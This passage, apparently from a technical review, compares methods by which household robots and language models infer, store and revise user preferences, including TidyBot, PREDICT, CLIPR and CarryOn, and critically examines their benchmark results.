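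The conveyor figures are averages of four runs with 20 objects each. Vats and colleagues report a saving of 23%, but that appears to be a percentage of COIL's own cost. As a percentage of C-ADL's cost, the saving is 19%. In a fifth run, the robot could not learn to handle a shiny white mug, and COIL assigned nearly everything to the person.

COIL's advantage on the conveyor depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. With COIL, the person handled more objects herself, about 12 compared with 10. If each question there also carried a penalty of 20 points, COIL saved 250 points by asking 12.5 fewer questions, which is more than its total advantage of 205 points. With a penalty below about 4 points per question, C-ADL's choices would have had a lower total penalty than COIL's, although COIL would then have planned differently. The researchers set the penalties themselves, and a trained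 program gave the demonstrations on the conveyor, so the experiment didn't measure how much effort anybody felt they had saved.

A fixed penalty for asking is also unrealistic when the person has just answered another question. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty for interrupting is highest immediately after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The consequences of a wrong guess vary too. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to play a resident who may undo what the robot did, go along with it or skip what she had planned. Some chores are also more urgent than others, since raw steak left outside the fridge needs putting away sooner than a laptop left on the sofa.

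COIL can average over every possible answer because there are only a few boxes, but a robot asking questions in open conversation has no list of possible answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a language model predict the user's answer by playing her role, then works out what the robot would gain from that answer. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to ask too few questions. They trained one on questions that made the right next action more likely, and it satisfied 6.1% more of new simulated users' preferences than the best alternative they tested.

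### What makes two chores alike

In COIL, the designers decide which jobs are similar. That works well for two mugs, but a category such as "kitchen" is much looser, and Ines may want the mugs and the bananas in different places. TAACo doesn't need such categories, because making a cake can be similar to making a smoothie in that both are enjoyable, and similar to using a drill in that both are noisy. The network learns which similarity matters to each person.

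Two chores can still share every concept on the list and call for different responses. Say Ines has two vases, both fragile and boring to dust, but she would let the robot dust only one of them because the other was her grandmother's. If she explains this, TAACo can add "sentimental value" to its list, but GPT-4 can't identify which vase has it from the word "vase" alone. In Patel and Chernova's kitchen example, TAACo's description includes a stove both for turning the stove on and for pouring oil into a pan on it, but doesn't include how the stove is used in each task. A person may mind the robot doing one and not the other.

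*PARAssist* compares jobs by 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and remembering things. It learns a person's preferences without asking her, by comparing the jobs she does herself with those she gives to the robot. In three staged laundry scenarios, the user had previously asked for help only with reaching up, bending down or lifting heavy things. She then asked for help with the laundry without saying what she needed. With the more thorough of two settings, at least one of the top two suggestions fitted both the task and the pattern of her earlier requests in 29 of 30 trials. No outside users took part, and the patterns were much more consistent than real habits.

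None of the 15 demands covers enjoyment, so the system cannot directly learn that Ines likes making smoothies. *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels* gives another reason to doubt that physical demands are enough to predict preferences. People who needed more help in daily life were more open to robot help with personal care, but their preferences for household chores were similar to those of independent people. However, the study compared groups, so an individual may still hand over the jobs that hurt her back.

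People can also judge similarity themselves. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and Shah (2023) asked people which robot motions were alike and used the answers to learn features that many users could share. On their account, two behaviours are different if they differ in even one feature that matters, whatever else they share. By the same principle, a robot would treat the two vases as different if it asked Ines about them and could tell them apart.

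## Inferring a general rule from a person's past behaviour

TAACo, the system that compares chores by concepts such as "noisy", learns partly from the reasons people give, but most of what a robot can record about someone comes without reasons. Suppose Ines took iced herbal tea or cold water every evening in the log. She may like her evening drinks cold, or she may avoid caffeine. Both rules fit all her choices, but if the kitchen has only iced coffee and hot camomile tea, the first rule predicts she will take the coffee and the second predicts the tea.

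More evenings of the same kind won't help, because a hundred glasses of cold water fit both rules as well as one does. The robot needs choices for which the rules make different predictions, and that depends on what Ines passed over. In this table, she takes iced herbal tea and leaves one other drink:

| Drink she passed over | If she only wants cold drinks | If she only avoids caffeine | Her choice is evidence for |
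|---|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee | She takes the iced tea | She takes the iced tea | Neither rule over the other |
| Hot camomile | She takes the iced tea | She could take either | Cold drinks |
| Iced coffee | She could take either | She takes the iced tea | No caffeine |

Suppose someone who wants cold drinks chooses iced tea over hot camomile 90% of the time, and someone who only avoids caffeine chooses each half the time. Each evening that Ines chooses the iced tea over the camomile multiplies the odds of the cold-drinks rule by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the robot starts by giving the two rules equal probability, three such evenings raise the probability of the cold-drinks rule to about 85%. The probability stays at 50% if the log doesn't record the camomile.

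Ines may also want both. Her choice between iced coffee and hot camomile would then show which matters more to her, but not whether she cares about the other at all. The last two rows of the table are more useful because the drinks in each pair differ in only one respect.

A language model can infer a general rule from a short log of a person's behaviour because it has learned relevant facts from its training text, such as that camomile contains no caffeine. It may still infer the wrong rule.

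### Summarising a few placements

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) used a language model in this way for a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them away. The user first types a few sample placements. In one of the paper's examples, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The program writes these placements as lines of code, followed by an unfinished comment that begins with "Summary". The language model completes the comment with the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet.

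A second prompt contains this rule, the available places and a list of new objects, but not the original examples. The model assigns each object to a place, so black socks go in the closet with the dark shirts.

The same four placements also fit a rule that socks go in the drawer and shirts in the closet, with the yellow shirt as an exception. When Wu and colleagues skipped the summary and had the model place new clothes directly from the examples, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, choices that largely fit this second rule. The colour rule is simpler because it needs no exception, and it is the one the paper intends. But the four placements don't prove it, and including one pair of black socks in the examples would have shown which rule was right.

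To measure how well the summaries work, Wu and colleagues created 96 scenarios in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each has two to five places, such as shelves or boxes, with two example objects for each place. The model then has to sort new objects into these places, two for each place and 672 in all. The main tests used a version of GPT-3, which is now a very old model.

| Method | New objects in the right place |
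|---|---|
| Common sense, without examples | 45.6% |
| Most similar example in WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of words | 67.5% |
| Examples without a summary | 78.5% |
| Most similar example according to CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 83.7% |
| The language model's summary | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The WordNet and CLIP rows show results for nearest-neighbour methods with *k* = 1. These methods do badly when they measure a different kind of similarity from the one the user cares about. For instance, Wu and colleagues say the CLIP method could store smart trousers with sweatpants when the person wanted to keep formal and casual clothes apart.

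The bottom row suggests that bad summaries caused most of the errors. The language model misplaced 8.8% of the new objects when it used its own summary and 2.5% when it used a person's. The remaining 2.5% shows that it sometimes misapplied a good rule. The bad summaries often listed the example objects instead of naming a category. Others merged the top and bottom drawers into "drawers", which made it impossible to tell them apart.

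An older version of GPT-3 produced more of these lists. It placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of the new ones. The newer version scored 91.8% and 91.2%, so its summaries worked almost as well for new objects as for the examples.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark's answers match what other people would infer from the examples. Forty people from the researchers' institutions made 960 judgements comparing the placements from the summaries with those from CLIP. They preferred the summaries' placements 47% of the time and CLIP's 19%, and otherwise had no preference. Their judgements agreed with the benchmark's answers 82% of the time, or 95% if a tie counts as agreement. This is good evidence that the benchmark's rules are natural readings of the examples, but nobody in the study supplied their own preferences, so it doesn't show how people organise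 their own homes.

People's real household arrangements are harder to summarise. On those in PARSEC, the best method, which also used a language model's summaries, was right for only 59% of objects.

### TidyBot on a real floor

The real robot had an arm on a wheeled base. It cleared ten objects from the floor three times in each of eight scenarios, and put 85.0% of the 240 objects in the right place. The overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects. Of those, the robot identified the right category for 95.5% and carried out the chosen movement for 96.2%. These three rates multiply to 85%, so errors in these steps account for all the failures. Once the robot had a category, the language model chose the right place every time.

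That perfect score is less impressive because the categories come from the summary itself. If the rule is "clothes on the sofa, cans in the recycling bin", the robot only has to decide whether an object is clothing or a can, and then look up the place. Using these categories also makes the robot's vision more reliable. CLIP identified 95.5% of the objects when it chose among the categories in the summary, but only 70.7% when it had to pick the exact object from a list of those in the scenario.

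A summary can also cover how to handle objects. From a few examples, the model inferred that the robot should set shirts down carefully and toss socks into place.

TidyBot doesn't need a survey of other people's habits, unlike the collaborative filtering used to sort groceries, but it depends entirely on the examples it gets. Hyk and Saisubramanian, who reran the method with newer models, note that it never asks the user questions. It also doesn't check whether its summary fits the examples.

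### Trying a rule out and checking its parts

The system in *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) acts on its current guess about a user's preferences, compares the result with what the user did, and revises the guess. It also splits the guess into separate preferences and checks each one against other episodes.

One test uses a simulated grid of 25 squares with seven coloured shapes. Each simulated user likes one colour and one shape, dislikes one colour and one shape, and is indifferent to the rest. On the way to a goal, the user collects objects they like and avoids those they dislike, but may also pick up a neutral object that lies on the shortest path. The language model gets a list of the objects and which ones the user picked up, but not where the objects were, so it can't distinguish a liked object from one that was just on the way.

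In the paper's illustration, the user takes a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon, and leaves a red pentagon and a red square. The user likes yellow and circles, dislikes red and squares, and is neutral about the green pentagon. A round might go as follows, though the guesses and later episodes are invented.

The agent starts with no preferences, goes straight to the goal and collects nothing. The language model compares this with the user's three objects and guesses that the user likes yellow, blue and green things. It splits the guess into three parts, and the agent tries again. The agent now takes the same three objects as the user, so the model stops revising its guess, even though two of the three parts are wrong. The model can revise its guess up to three times if the agent's attempts still differ from the user's.

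Next, the language model rates how well each part fits other episodes with the same user, from +2 for strong support to −2 for strong contradiction. The system drops any part whose average rating is below 0.25. In the second episode, the user takes a yellow pentagon and leaves a blue square. In the third, the user takes a green circle and leaves a blue triangle.

| Part of the guess | First episode | Second | Third | Average | Result |
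|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes yellow | +2 | +2 | 0 | 1.33 | Keep |
| Likes blue | +2 | −2 | −2 | −0.67 | Drop |
| Likes green | +2 | 0 | +2 | 1.33 | Keep |

The check rejects "likes blue" because the user twice left a blue object unselected. The prompt for revising the guess also includes an instruction for the model to consider the objects the user did not select. But "likes green" passes the check because the circle the user wanted happened to be green. More episodes might correct this.

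For Ines, "likes cold drinks" and "likes caffeine-free drinks" would both pass the check on every evening in her log. The check can remove a rule that other episodes contradict, but it can't distinguish between two rules that all the episodes support.

### What each check added

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report the gain from each step on a scale where an agent with no preferences scores 0 and one with the user's true preferences scores 100. The gains below are averages over the grid and two writing tasks, except for splitting, which applies only to the writing tasks.

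| Step | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Comparing the user's behaviour with one attempt by the agent | 0.8 |
| Allowing up to three revisions | 4.3 |
| Making a new attempt after each revision | 3.9 |
| Splitting the guess into parts | No clear gain |
| Checking the parts against other episodes | 4.6 |

The paper reports 2.3 points for the first step, but its results give 0.8, which is consistent with its reported total of 9.0 for the first three steps. Checking added between 1.6 and 7.0 points, with the largest gain on the grid. Splitting didn't raise the average, but it made the results much more consistent across runs.

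The paper's headline gains are much larger, mostly because they are measured against a weak baseline. On the grid, the full system scored 69, which was 66 points more than a neural network trained to copy the user's moves, which scored about 3. A simple version of PREDICT, with one revision and no checks, scored 61.

On the writing tasks, PREDICT beat CIPHER, an earlier method that infers preferences in a single step, by 41 points. The simple version of PREDICT is essentially CIPHER with different prompts, and it beat CIPHER by about 31 points, so better prompts account for roughly three quarters of the improvement.

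The agent also acted better than its inferred preferences would suggest. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measure the overlap between the inferred and true preferences by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The average on the grid was 0.49, so the sets often differed substantially, even though the agent's score was 69. A wrong preference does no harm in an episode where it never affects a choice. Good behaviour in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that the robot has inferred the right preferences.

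### When examples work better than a rule

In the writing tasks, GPT-4o played users with preferences such as screenplay style or sharp criticism, which the system had to infer from sample summaries and emails. A model that received the user's earlier texts as examples, but no stated preferences, did better than PREDICT on summaries and equally well on emails. In TidyBot's tests, however, summarising the examples had worked clearly better than using the examples alone.

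The difference probably depends on how easily the preference can be described in words. "Light clothes in the drawer" covers everything the robot needs, but a sample screenplay conveys the format better than a list of its features. PREDICT tended to describe such a format with several imperfect preferences, such as ones about hashtags and emojis when the user wanted the style of a tweet. It did better than the examples on preferences about tone. Combining examples with stated preferences worked best, adding 18 points to PREDICT's score.

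This suggests that a robot should keep the episodes as well as the rule. If Ines likes the table set in a particular way, a picture of her set table may be more useful to the robot than a written description.

A follow-up, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), repeated the writing tests with four language models. Comparing and revising added 14.8 points, but checking against other texts added less than 2. The preferences this check removed were mostly harmless, because they described things the model would have done anyway or applied only to one text. An unnecessary rule could do more damage in a kitchen, where a robot that wrongly concludes that Ines dislikes glass will avoid every glass in the cupboard.

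In the follow-up, 16 human judges preferred the combination of examples and stated preferences to examples alone in 69% of comparisons. As in the TidyBot study, they judged how well the results matched preferences the researchers had supplied. The revising and checking use about six times as much text as the simple version, which adds cost and would probably slow a robot down.

### Preferences in unlabelled demonstrations

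TidyBot and PREDICT both receive a written record of what the person did. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also tests models that have to infer what the person did from video. A later revision of the paper uses newer models.

Their benchmark covers 290 preferences in simulated homes and other buildings. Of these, 75 concern a detail of a single action, such as filling a cup halfway; 135 concern how to handle things and where to put them; and 80 concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning after cooking. The main experiments use only the last two kinds.

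Each of the 5,000 test cases contains three demonstrations and a vague instruction in a new room. The input doesn't specify which preference the demonstrations express, and they usually contain several regularities, so the model has to infer which one matters for the new task.

In one example, the preference is to put fruit on the bed. Across the demonstrations, oranges, an apple, a banana and a strawberry go on the bed, a DVD and a pen on the table, a textbook on the bookshelf and a sandwich on the counter. Without the sandwich, the rule could just as well be "food goes on the bed". The new room contains a grape, a banana and a pencil. GPT-4.1, which Xu and colleagues tested for an earlier version, put both fruits on the bed but left the pencil where it was, when ideally it would have put it on the table, like the pen. A small Llama 3 model put all three objects on the bed.

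Gemini 3.1 Pro received the demonstrations as video at one frame per second. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek v4 Pro received a written list of the objects and actions, which removed most of the difficulty of perceiving them. The table shows how often two of these models named the right preference. In the table, "placement" includes preferences about how to handle things.

| Model and kind of preference | No demonstrations | Demonstrations in other rooms | Demonstrations in the same room |
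|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement | 82.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5, order of tasks | 18.7% | 78.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 31.9% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order of tasks | 14.3% | 52.1% | 68.2% |

GPT-5.5 named the right placement preference 82.0% of the time without having seen the person do anything. With 135 preferences of this kind, a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the 82.0% to common sense, which would mean that many of the simulated people want what most people want. The instruction and the room may also rule out most of the alternatives. Either way, the demonstrations added only about 10 points, so the 92.5% is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 learns one person's habits. The order of tasks is a much better test, because common sense helped little there and the demonstrations added 59 points.

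Changing the room hardly affected the placement results, but it lowered accuracy on task order by 9 points for GPT-5.5 and 16 for Gemini. Xu and colleagues conclude that a preference expressed in words carries over to new rooms, while models that learn from video partly tie the preference to the room in the video. Gemini's results fit this explanation. Those of EILEV, an older video model, fit less well because its accuracy fell by only 5 points, though it started at just 38%.

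The comparison also changes two things at once, since the models given written input are different models and don't have to recognise anything in a picture. All of these scores measure whether a model named the preference, not whether stating a rule makes a robot's plans carry over better to new situations.

### Naming a preference and acting on it

Xu and colleagues test the models' plans by counting the steps someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn each plan into the correct one. Correct plans average about 16 steps for placement and 36 for the order of tasks. The models planned in three ways: directly from the demonstrations, after stating the preference they had inferred, or after receiving the true preference.

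| Model and kind of preference | Directly from demonstrations | After stating a preference | With the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5, order of tasks | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order of tasks | 24.5 | 12.6 | 10.2 |

For placement, the models plan almost perfectly once they have the right preference. GPT-5.5 could name that preference 92.5% of the time, but when it planned directly from the demonstrations, it got about six steps wrong in a 16-step plan. A model can therefore recognise a preference when asked about it but fail to follow it in a plan. In one case, after demonstrations of someone washing fruit before cutting it, Gemini often planned to cut the fruit unwashed. It was much more likely to include the washing when it first wrote down that the user goes to the sink before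 using the knife.

GPT-5.5's wrong answers don't seem to explain all the errors it made after stating a preference. It named 7.5% of the placement preferences incorrectly. If these wrong answers alone accounted for the difference between 2.4 and 0.1 errors per plan, each would have added about 30 errors to a plan that should have about 16 steps. So some plans probably went wrong even though the scoring had accepted the stated preference.

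Xu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is finding the preference rather than planning, which is right for placement but not for the order of tasks. On task order, GPT-5.5 made 12.5 errors when it had to infer the preference and still made 9.8 when given the true one. Most of the errors it makes after inferring a preference are therefore planning errors. A robot might work out that Ines wants the counters clean before she cooks and still plan the tasks poorly.

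Much of the benefit of stating a preference comes from considering it in the first place. In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider the user's preference silently and write only the plan. This lowered Gemini's placement errors from 8.7 to 4.6, compared with 4.3 when it wrote the preference down. Writing it down helped more with the order of tasks. It also gives Ines a sentence that she can read and correct.

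### Choosing from a list of preferences

When Xu and colleagues have the model infer a preference before planning, their prompt lists "all possible preferences" for it to choose from. The prompt for planning directly from the demonstrations has no such list. Some of the advantage of inferring the preference first may therefore come from having the right answer in the list.

With the list, the task becomes classification, because these models choose from a fixed list of preferences, much as Mini chooses from a fixed list of activities. This is still an advance, because a preference covers more situations than an activity does. A model that picks "put fruit on the bed" can apply it to a grape that wasn't in the demonstrations, in a new room. The results are reasonable evidence that a model can recognise a familiar kind of preference and apply it to new items in a new place.

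Choosing the right preference from a list is not evidence that a model can discover one nobody thought to list. If Ines keeps her fruit in the order she plans to eat it, but the list contains only places for fruit, the model has to pick something else because the prompt doesn't offer the option of saying that nothing fits. The list can also hide the fact that one behaviour fits several preferences. If it includes "serve cold drinks" but nothing about caffeine, the model will give the right answer for someone who likes cold drinks, even if that person's past choices fit a rule about caffeine equally well.

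PREDICT's grid is similarly restricted, since the model must express each preference as "likes" or "dislikes" followed by one colour or shape. PREDICT's writing tests and TidyBot are more open because the model can write any sentence. But TidyBot still receives a complete list of places, and every new object belongs in a place that already has two examples, so it never has to place something like a bicycle helmet when all the examples are clothes and books.

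The users in these tests behave more consistently than real people. Wu and colleagues wrote the preferences for their scenarios. A planning program controlled the users on PREDICT's grid and in Xu and colleagues' simulated rooms, and GPT-4o simulated the writers. Ines will sometimes take a hot drink just because she is cold, or water because it is nearest.

All three systems also commit to one description of what the person wants. PREDICT can keep "likes cold drinks" and "likes caffeine-free drinks" together, but it then treats both as true instead of being uncertain which one is. A robot that kept them as alternatives could keep serving iced herbal tea every evening, because it fits both rules. It would need to find out which rule was right only when the kitchen had nothing but iced coffee and hot camomile, and it could then ask Ines.

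## Asking the person, keeping the answers as rules, and acting on them

A robot that can't tell whether Ines likes cold drinks or avoids caffeine can ask her. Her answer could settle the question, which watching her choose cold water a hundred times would not. For the answer to help, the robot must ask about the right thing, store the answer in a form it can use, and find out when the stored version is wrong. Hyk and Saisubramanian built a system for this called CLIPR (Conversational Learning for Inferring Preferences and Reasoning). It asks some questions at the start, turns the answers into a numbered list of preference rules, and asks again only if its choices become unexpectedly worse.

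### Finding out what to ask

CLIPR starts with about ten example requests, each with a list of possible actions but no label showing which one the person would prefer. A language model looks for *preference dimensions*, which are attributes that differ between the actions and may affect the person's choice, such as the temperature or sweetness of a drink. It skips dimensions that the conversation has already settled and asks about one that remains. It repeats this analysis after each answer until it judges that it could write down all the relevant preferences or reaches the question limit, which was ten in the main tests.

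Basing the questions on examples keeps them relevant to the robot's job but limits what they cover. If no example includes a visitor, the robot may never learn that Ines drinks something different when her mother comes.

The model then writes the rules, and this step can introduce errors. For the study participant who wanted no caffeine after 2 pm, the model wrote a rule to avoid it "after lunch". If she finishes lunch at 12:30 pm and asks for a drink at 1 pm, the robot will rule out coffee, although she had allowed it.

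To choose an action, the model receives the rules, a description of the situation and a numbered list of actions, then picks a number. In one example, a person wants cold drinks and no caffeine after lunch. It is 3 pm, and the choices are hot coffee, iced tea and cola, all of which normally contain caffeine. The model picks the iced tea, calls it "non-caffeinated style" and rates its confidence at 9 out of 10. Iced tea may well be the best of the three if the person only mildly prefers to avoid caffeine. If a doctor had forbidden it, the robot should bring none of them, but the prompt requires the model to choose one.

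### Deciding when to ask again

CLIPR assumes that after every decision the person either accepts it or names the action she wanted. It groups decisions into batches and checks at regular intervals whether the latest batch was unusually bad:

$$\mu - a > \alpha\sigma$$

Here *a* is the accuracy of the latest batch, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of all the batch accuracies so far, and *α* sets how large a drop has to be. Hyk and Saisubramanian used 1.5 for *α*.

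Suppose the robot gets 9, 8, 9 and 8 of Ines's drinks right in four batches of ten, then only 4 in the fifth. The mean accuracy is 0.76 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. The latest batch is 0.36 below the mean, which is more than 1.5 standard deviations (0.28), so CLIPR reviews its rules. The language model decides whether to investigate the drop, then whether to ask Ines about it, and then whether to add a new rule based on her answer. If most of the mistakes happened while her mother was visiting, the robot might ask about that and learn that she and her mother drink hot tea together.

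Because the formula detects drops, it can miss steady failure. If the robot brings the wrong drink half the time from the beginning, the mean is low too, and no batch stands out. CLIPR always reviews its rules after the first batch, which gives it one early chance to catch this. But the formula can't trigger a review after the second or third batch, even if every choice in that batch was wrong. The mean and standard deviation include the latest batch, and one value out of three can never be more than about 1.41 standard deviations from their mean.

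### Testing a new rule on old decisions

CLIPR tests a revised list of rules on the decisions it made under the current list, and adopts the revision only if accuracy on those decisions is no lower than before.

To test this safeguard, the researchers had a simulated user give answers that contradicted its true preferences. Across three datasets, the language models proposed 33 revisions and CLIPR accepted 8. Accuracy was 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher with the safeguard than without it. Some bad revisions can still pass if they would not have changed any old decisions.

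In another test, CLIPR started with either no rules or rules that stated the opposite of what the user wanted. In both cases, it was significantly more accurate with its feedback loop than without it.

The rules are ordinary sentences, so a different language model can use them. When Hyk and Saisubramanian swapped rules among four models, many rules from another model worked about as well as the model's own, and some worked better, though the results varied with the dataset and the pair of models. A household could therefore replace the robot's language model without answering all the questions again.

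### Rules, transcripts and corrections

Another method, GATE, asks open-ended questions much like CLIPR, but instead of writing rules, it keeps the transcript and gives it to the language model with each new request. CIPHER infers a preference from the difference between what the system did and the user's correction, without interviewing the user.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested these methods on ambiguous requests to a kitchen robot (AmbiK), decisions about where to put household objects (Housekeep), and requests to fetch things such as a soda (Mobile Manipulation). They also included TidyBot's method of summarising examples. The table shows how often each method chose the preferred action, averaged over language models. For CIPHER, it shows the better of two versions.

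| Method | Kitchen | Putting away | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| TidyBot's summaries | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Examples with answers, no summary | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| No preference information | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

CLIPR has the highest average in every column, but two of its leads are small. In the kitchen, ten examples with the right answers did about as well as a conversation. For putting things away, CLIPR led CIPHER by 3.4 points, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 15.3 points across language models.

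Asking helped most with fetching, where the simulated user had a strict ranking within each category, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. The methods that used only examples did no better than a model with no information about the user, probably because 11 examples reveal little about so many rankings. A robot that can ask could learn a whole ranking from one answer.

In these tests, the researchers fixed one set of preferences per dataset and had a language model play the user, with instructions never to add other preferences. For Housekeep, they made the user's favourite place for each kind of object the one that annotators most often accepted, so the simulated user's preferences are close to an average of the annotators' preferences. As Hyk and Saisubramanian point out, these tests measure whether a method can recover a known set of preferences, not whether real people have preferences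 like these.

CLIPR also made up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, and each call takes time and costs money. Some of the saving probably comes from making ten decisions in one call. A household robot usually gets one request at a time, so it would save less. The advantage also shrinks when the calls used for the initial interview are spread over fewer decisions. CIPHER's efficiency score, which combines accuracy with the number of calls, was 3% to 8% of CLIPR's on the three larger datasets, but about a quarter of CLIPR's on a smaller set of 55 kitchen scenarios.

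### A study with 30 people

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in random order. CLIPR and GATE could each ask a participant up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. The researchers then tested the methods on 14 scenarios similar to the examples and 41 that differed from them, for instance with new foods, a different social setting or no kitchen.

| | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
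|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| New cases | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

On familiar cases, CLIPR was significantly more accurate than both GATE and CIPHER, and it led GATE by about two of the 14 decisions. On new cases, only its lead over CIPHER was significant, and it led GATE by less than one decision in 41.

All three methods did better on the new cases than on the familiar ones, which suggests that the new cases were easier. In a separate test with a simulated user, language models with no information about the user's preferences chose correctly in 78.7% of the new cases and 55.4% of the familiar ones. CIPHER's 80.5% is barely higher than that 78.7%. So the 87.3% is weaker evidence than it seems that CLIPR's rules carry over to new situations.

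In the same simulated test, however, GATE's transcript did just as well as CLIPR's rules when the conversation could run to 15 turns and the user was perfectly consistent. GATE got every familiar case right, while CLIPR scored 94.6%. On new cases, GATE scored 96.3% and CLIPR 97.6%. Writing rules may help most when the conversation is short or the person's answers are unclear.

Participants found CLIPR less effortful and less frustrating, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. However, each scenario has one answer marked as correct, and the researchers used a fixed set of preferences across all the methods, so the accuracy figures may partly reflect how well the methods recovered that set rather than participants' own tastes.

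Even if the figures are right, the conditions were easier than those in a home. CLIPR chose from a short list that always contained the preferred action, and it assumes that the user gives feedback on every decision. If Ines politely drank the wrong tea and said nothing, the robot would count that as a success.

### When Ines changes her mind

CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay the same. Its revisions are meant to repair misunderstandings, and the test on old decisions can block a revision that reflects a change in preference. Suppose the robot has brought Ines 40 cold drinks since its last revision, all of them right. In winter she wants hot drinks, so the next ten cold ones are wrong. The current rule is right for 40 of the 50 decisions and "serve drinks hot" for only ten, so CLIPR rejects the new rule.

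A rule with a condition, such as "Serve drinks hot in winter and cold otherwise", would pass because it is right for all 50 orders, provided the robot recorded the date of each one. But if Ines has given up cold drinks for good, no season or other context separates the old orders from the new ones, and CLIPR has no way to mark old evidence as out of date.

A robot can also replace a stored preference as soon as the person revises it. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that keeps a profile of each user's preferences, habits and belongings. A planning program is instructed to store lasting preferences in this profile and to keep temporary requests, such as "no ham today", in the current conversation. After each job, another program checks the conversation for lasting preferences that the planner missed. If the user changes or withdraws a preference, the system replaces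 or deletes the entry.

Ines would then get hot drinks from the day she asked for them. But a misunderstood remark would take effect just as quickly. Hyk and Saisubramanian object to methods that rewrite their model of the user after every correction, because a single ambiguous answer can overwrite preferences that were working well. A robot could combine the two approaches by applying clear statements at once and testing only the changes it infers.

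### From a stored preference to a sandwich

Wang and colleagues tested stored preferences on a real robot arm with toast, lettuce and ham. In one condition, a user described their preferences, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then asked only for a sandwich. The planner chose the right step in all 24 cases, as it did when the request spelled out how to make the sandwich. When the user had revised a preference in the meantime, it chose correctly in 20 of 24 cases.

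Updating a preference therefore looks harder than remembering one, but the evidence is weak. A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time even if the steps were independent. Several steps belong to the same sandwich, however, so one misunderstanding could cause more than one error.

In a second experiment, the robot had to pack items such as a cap, an umbrella or a towel for activities like running or going to work, and it looked up the weather online. The two users had different habits. The robot chose correctly in 16 of 16 cases when it had the user's habits in memory, and in 16 of 20 when it knew everything except the habits. When it had both users' profiles in memory, as a robot in a shared house would, and one user made a request, it chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases.

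The robot's records of where things are can also go out of date. In simulation, Wang and colleagues moved objects after the robot had stored their locations. The robot fully corrected its memory, adding the new location and deleting the old one, in 153 of 176 trials. It then chose the right place for the next request in 168. In at least 15 trials, then, it chose the right place while its memory was still partly wrong, so correct behaviour can hide a mistake in what the robot has stored, as with PREDICT's grid.

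These results measure how often the robot chose correctly, not whether it finished the sandwich. The arm is controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motion, and it often needs help. In one test, someone took the object from the gripper and put it down elsewhere. The model alone completed 3 of 20 such attempts. With a recovery routine that the researchers had improved after earlier failures, the robot completed 18.

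Two demonstrations combined all the parts. A vegetarian user asked for food, and the robot's memory listed a carrot under a lid. In one run, the robot found the carrot, steered around an obstacle, picked the carrot up again after someone knocked it loose, and served it. In the other, it found meat, corrected its record and served nothing. The demonstrations show that the parts can work together, but two runs are too few to estimate a success rate. Vegetarianism is also difficult to handle as a revisable preference, because a wrong update could lead the robot to serve the user meat, which is a more serious mistake than serving tea at the wrong temperature.

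### Acting on an incomplete request

A request can be ambiguous about the job itself. When Ines says "help me with the laundry", she could mean the washer, the detergent or the sock on the floor. *PARAssist* has a language model list possible jobs and gives each one two scores. The relevance score reflects how well the job fits what she is doing. The preference score uses the pattern of her earlier requests to estimate how likely she is to want help with it. The system multiplies the two scores and suggests the highest-scoring jobs.

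Suppose Ines has recently asked the robot to do everything that involves bending down. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Possible job | Relevance | Preference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sock by the washer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Press the start button | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Pick up a toy in the hall | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, a job has to do well on both. The toy fits her usual requests but has nothing to do with the laundry. The button is part of the laundry, but she can easily press it herself.

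The researchers checked this by removing one score at a time in their staged laundry scenarios. Without the preference score, in 7 of 10 trials about reaching up and 6 of 10 about heavy lifting, neither of the top two suggestions matched the user's earlier requests. Without the relevance score, the first suggestion in 4 of the 10 reaching trials did nothing to help start the washer.

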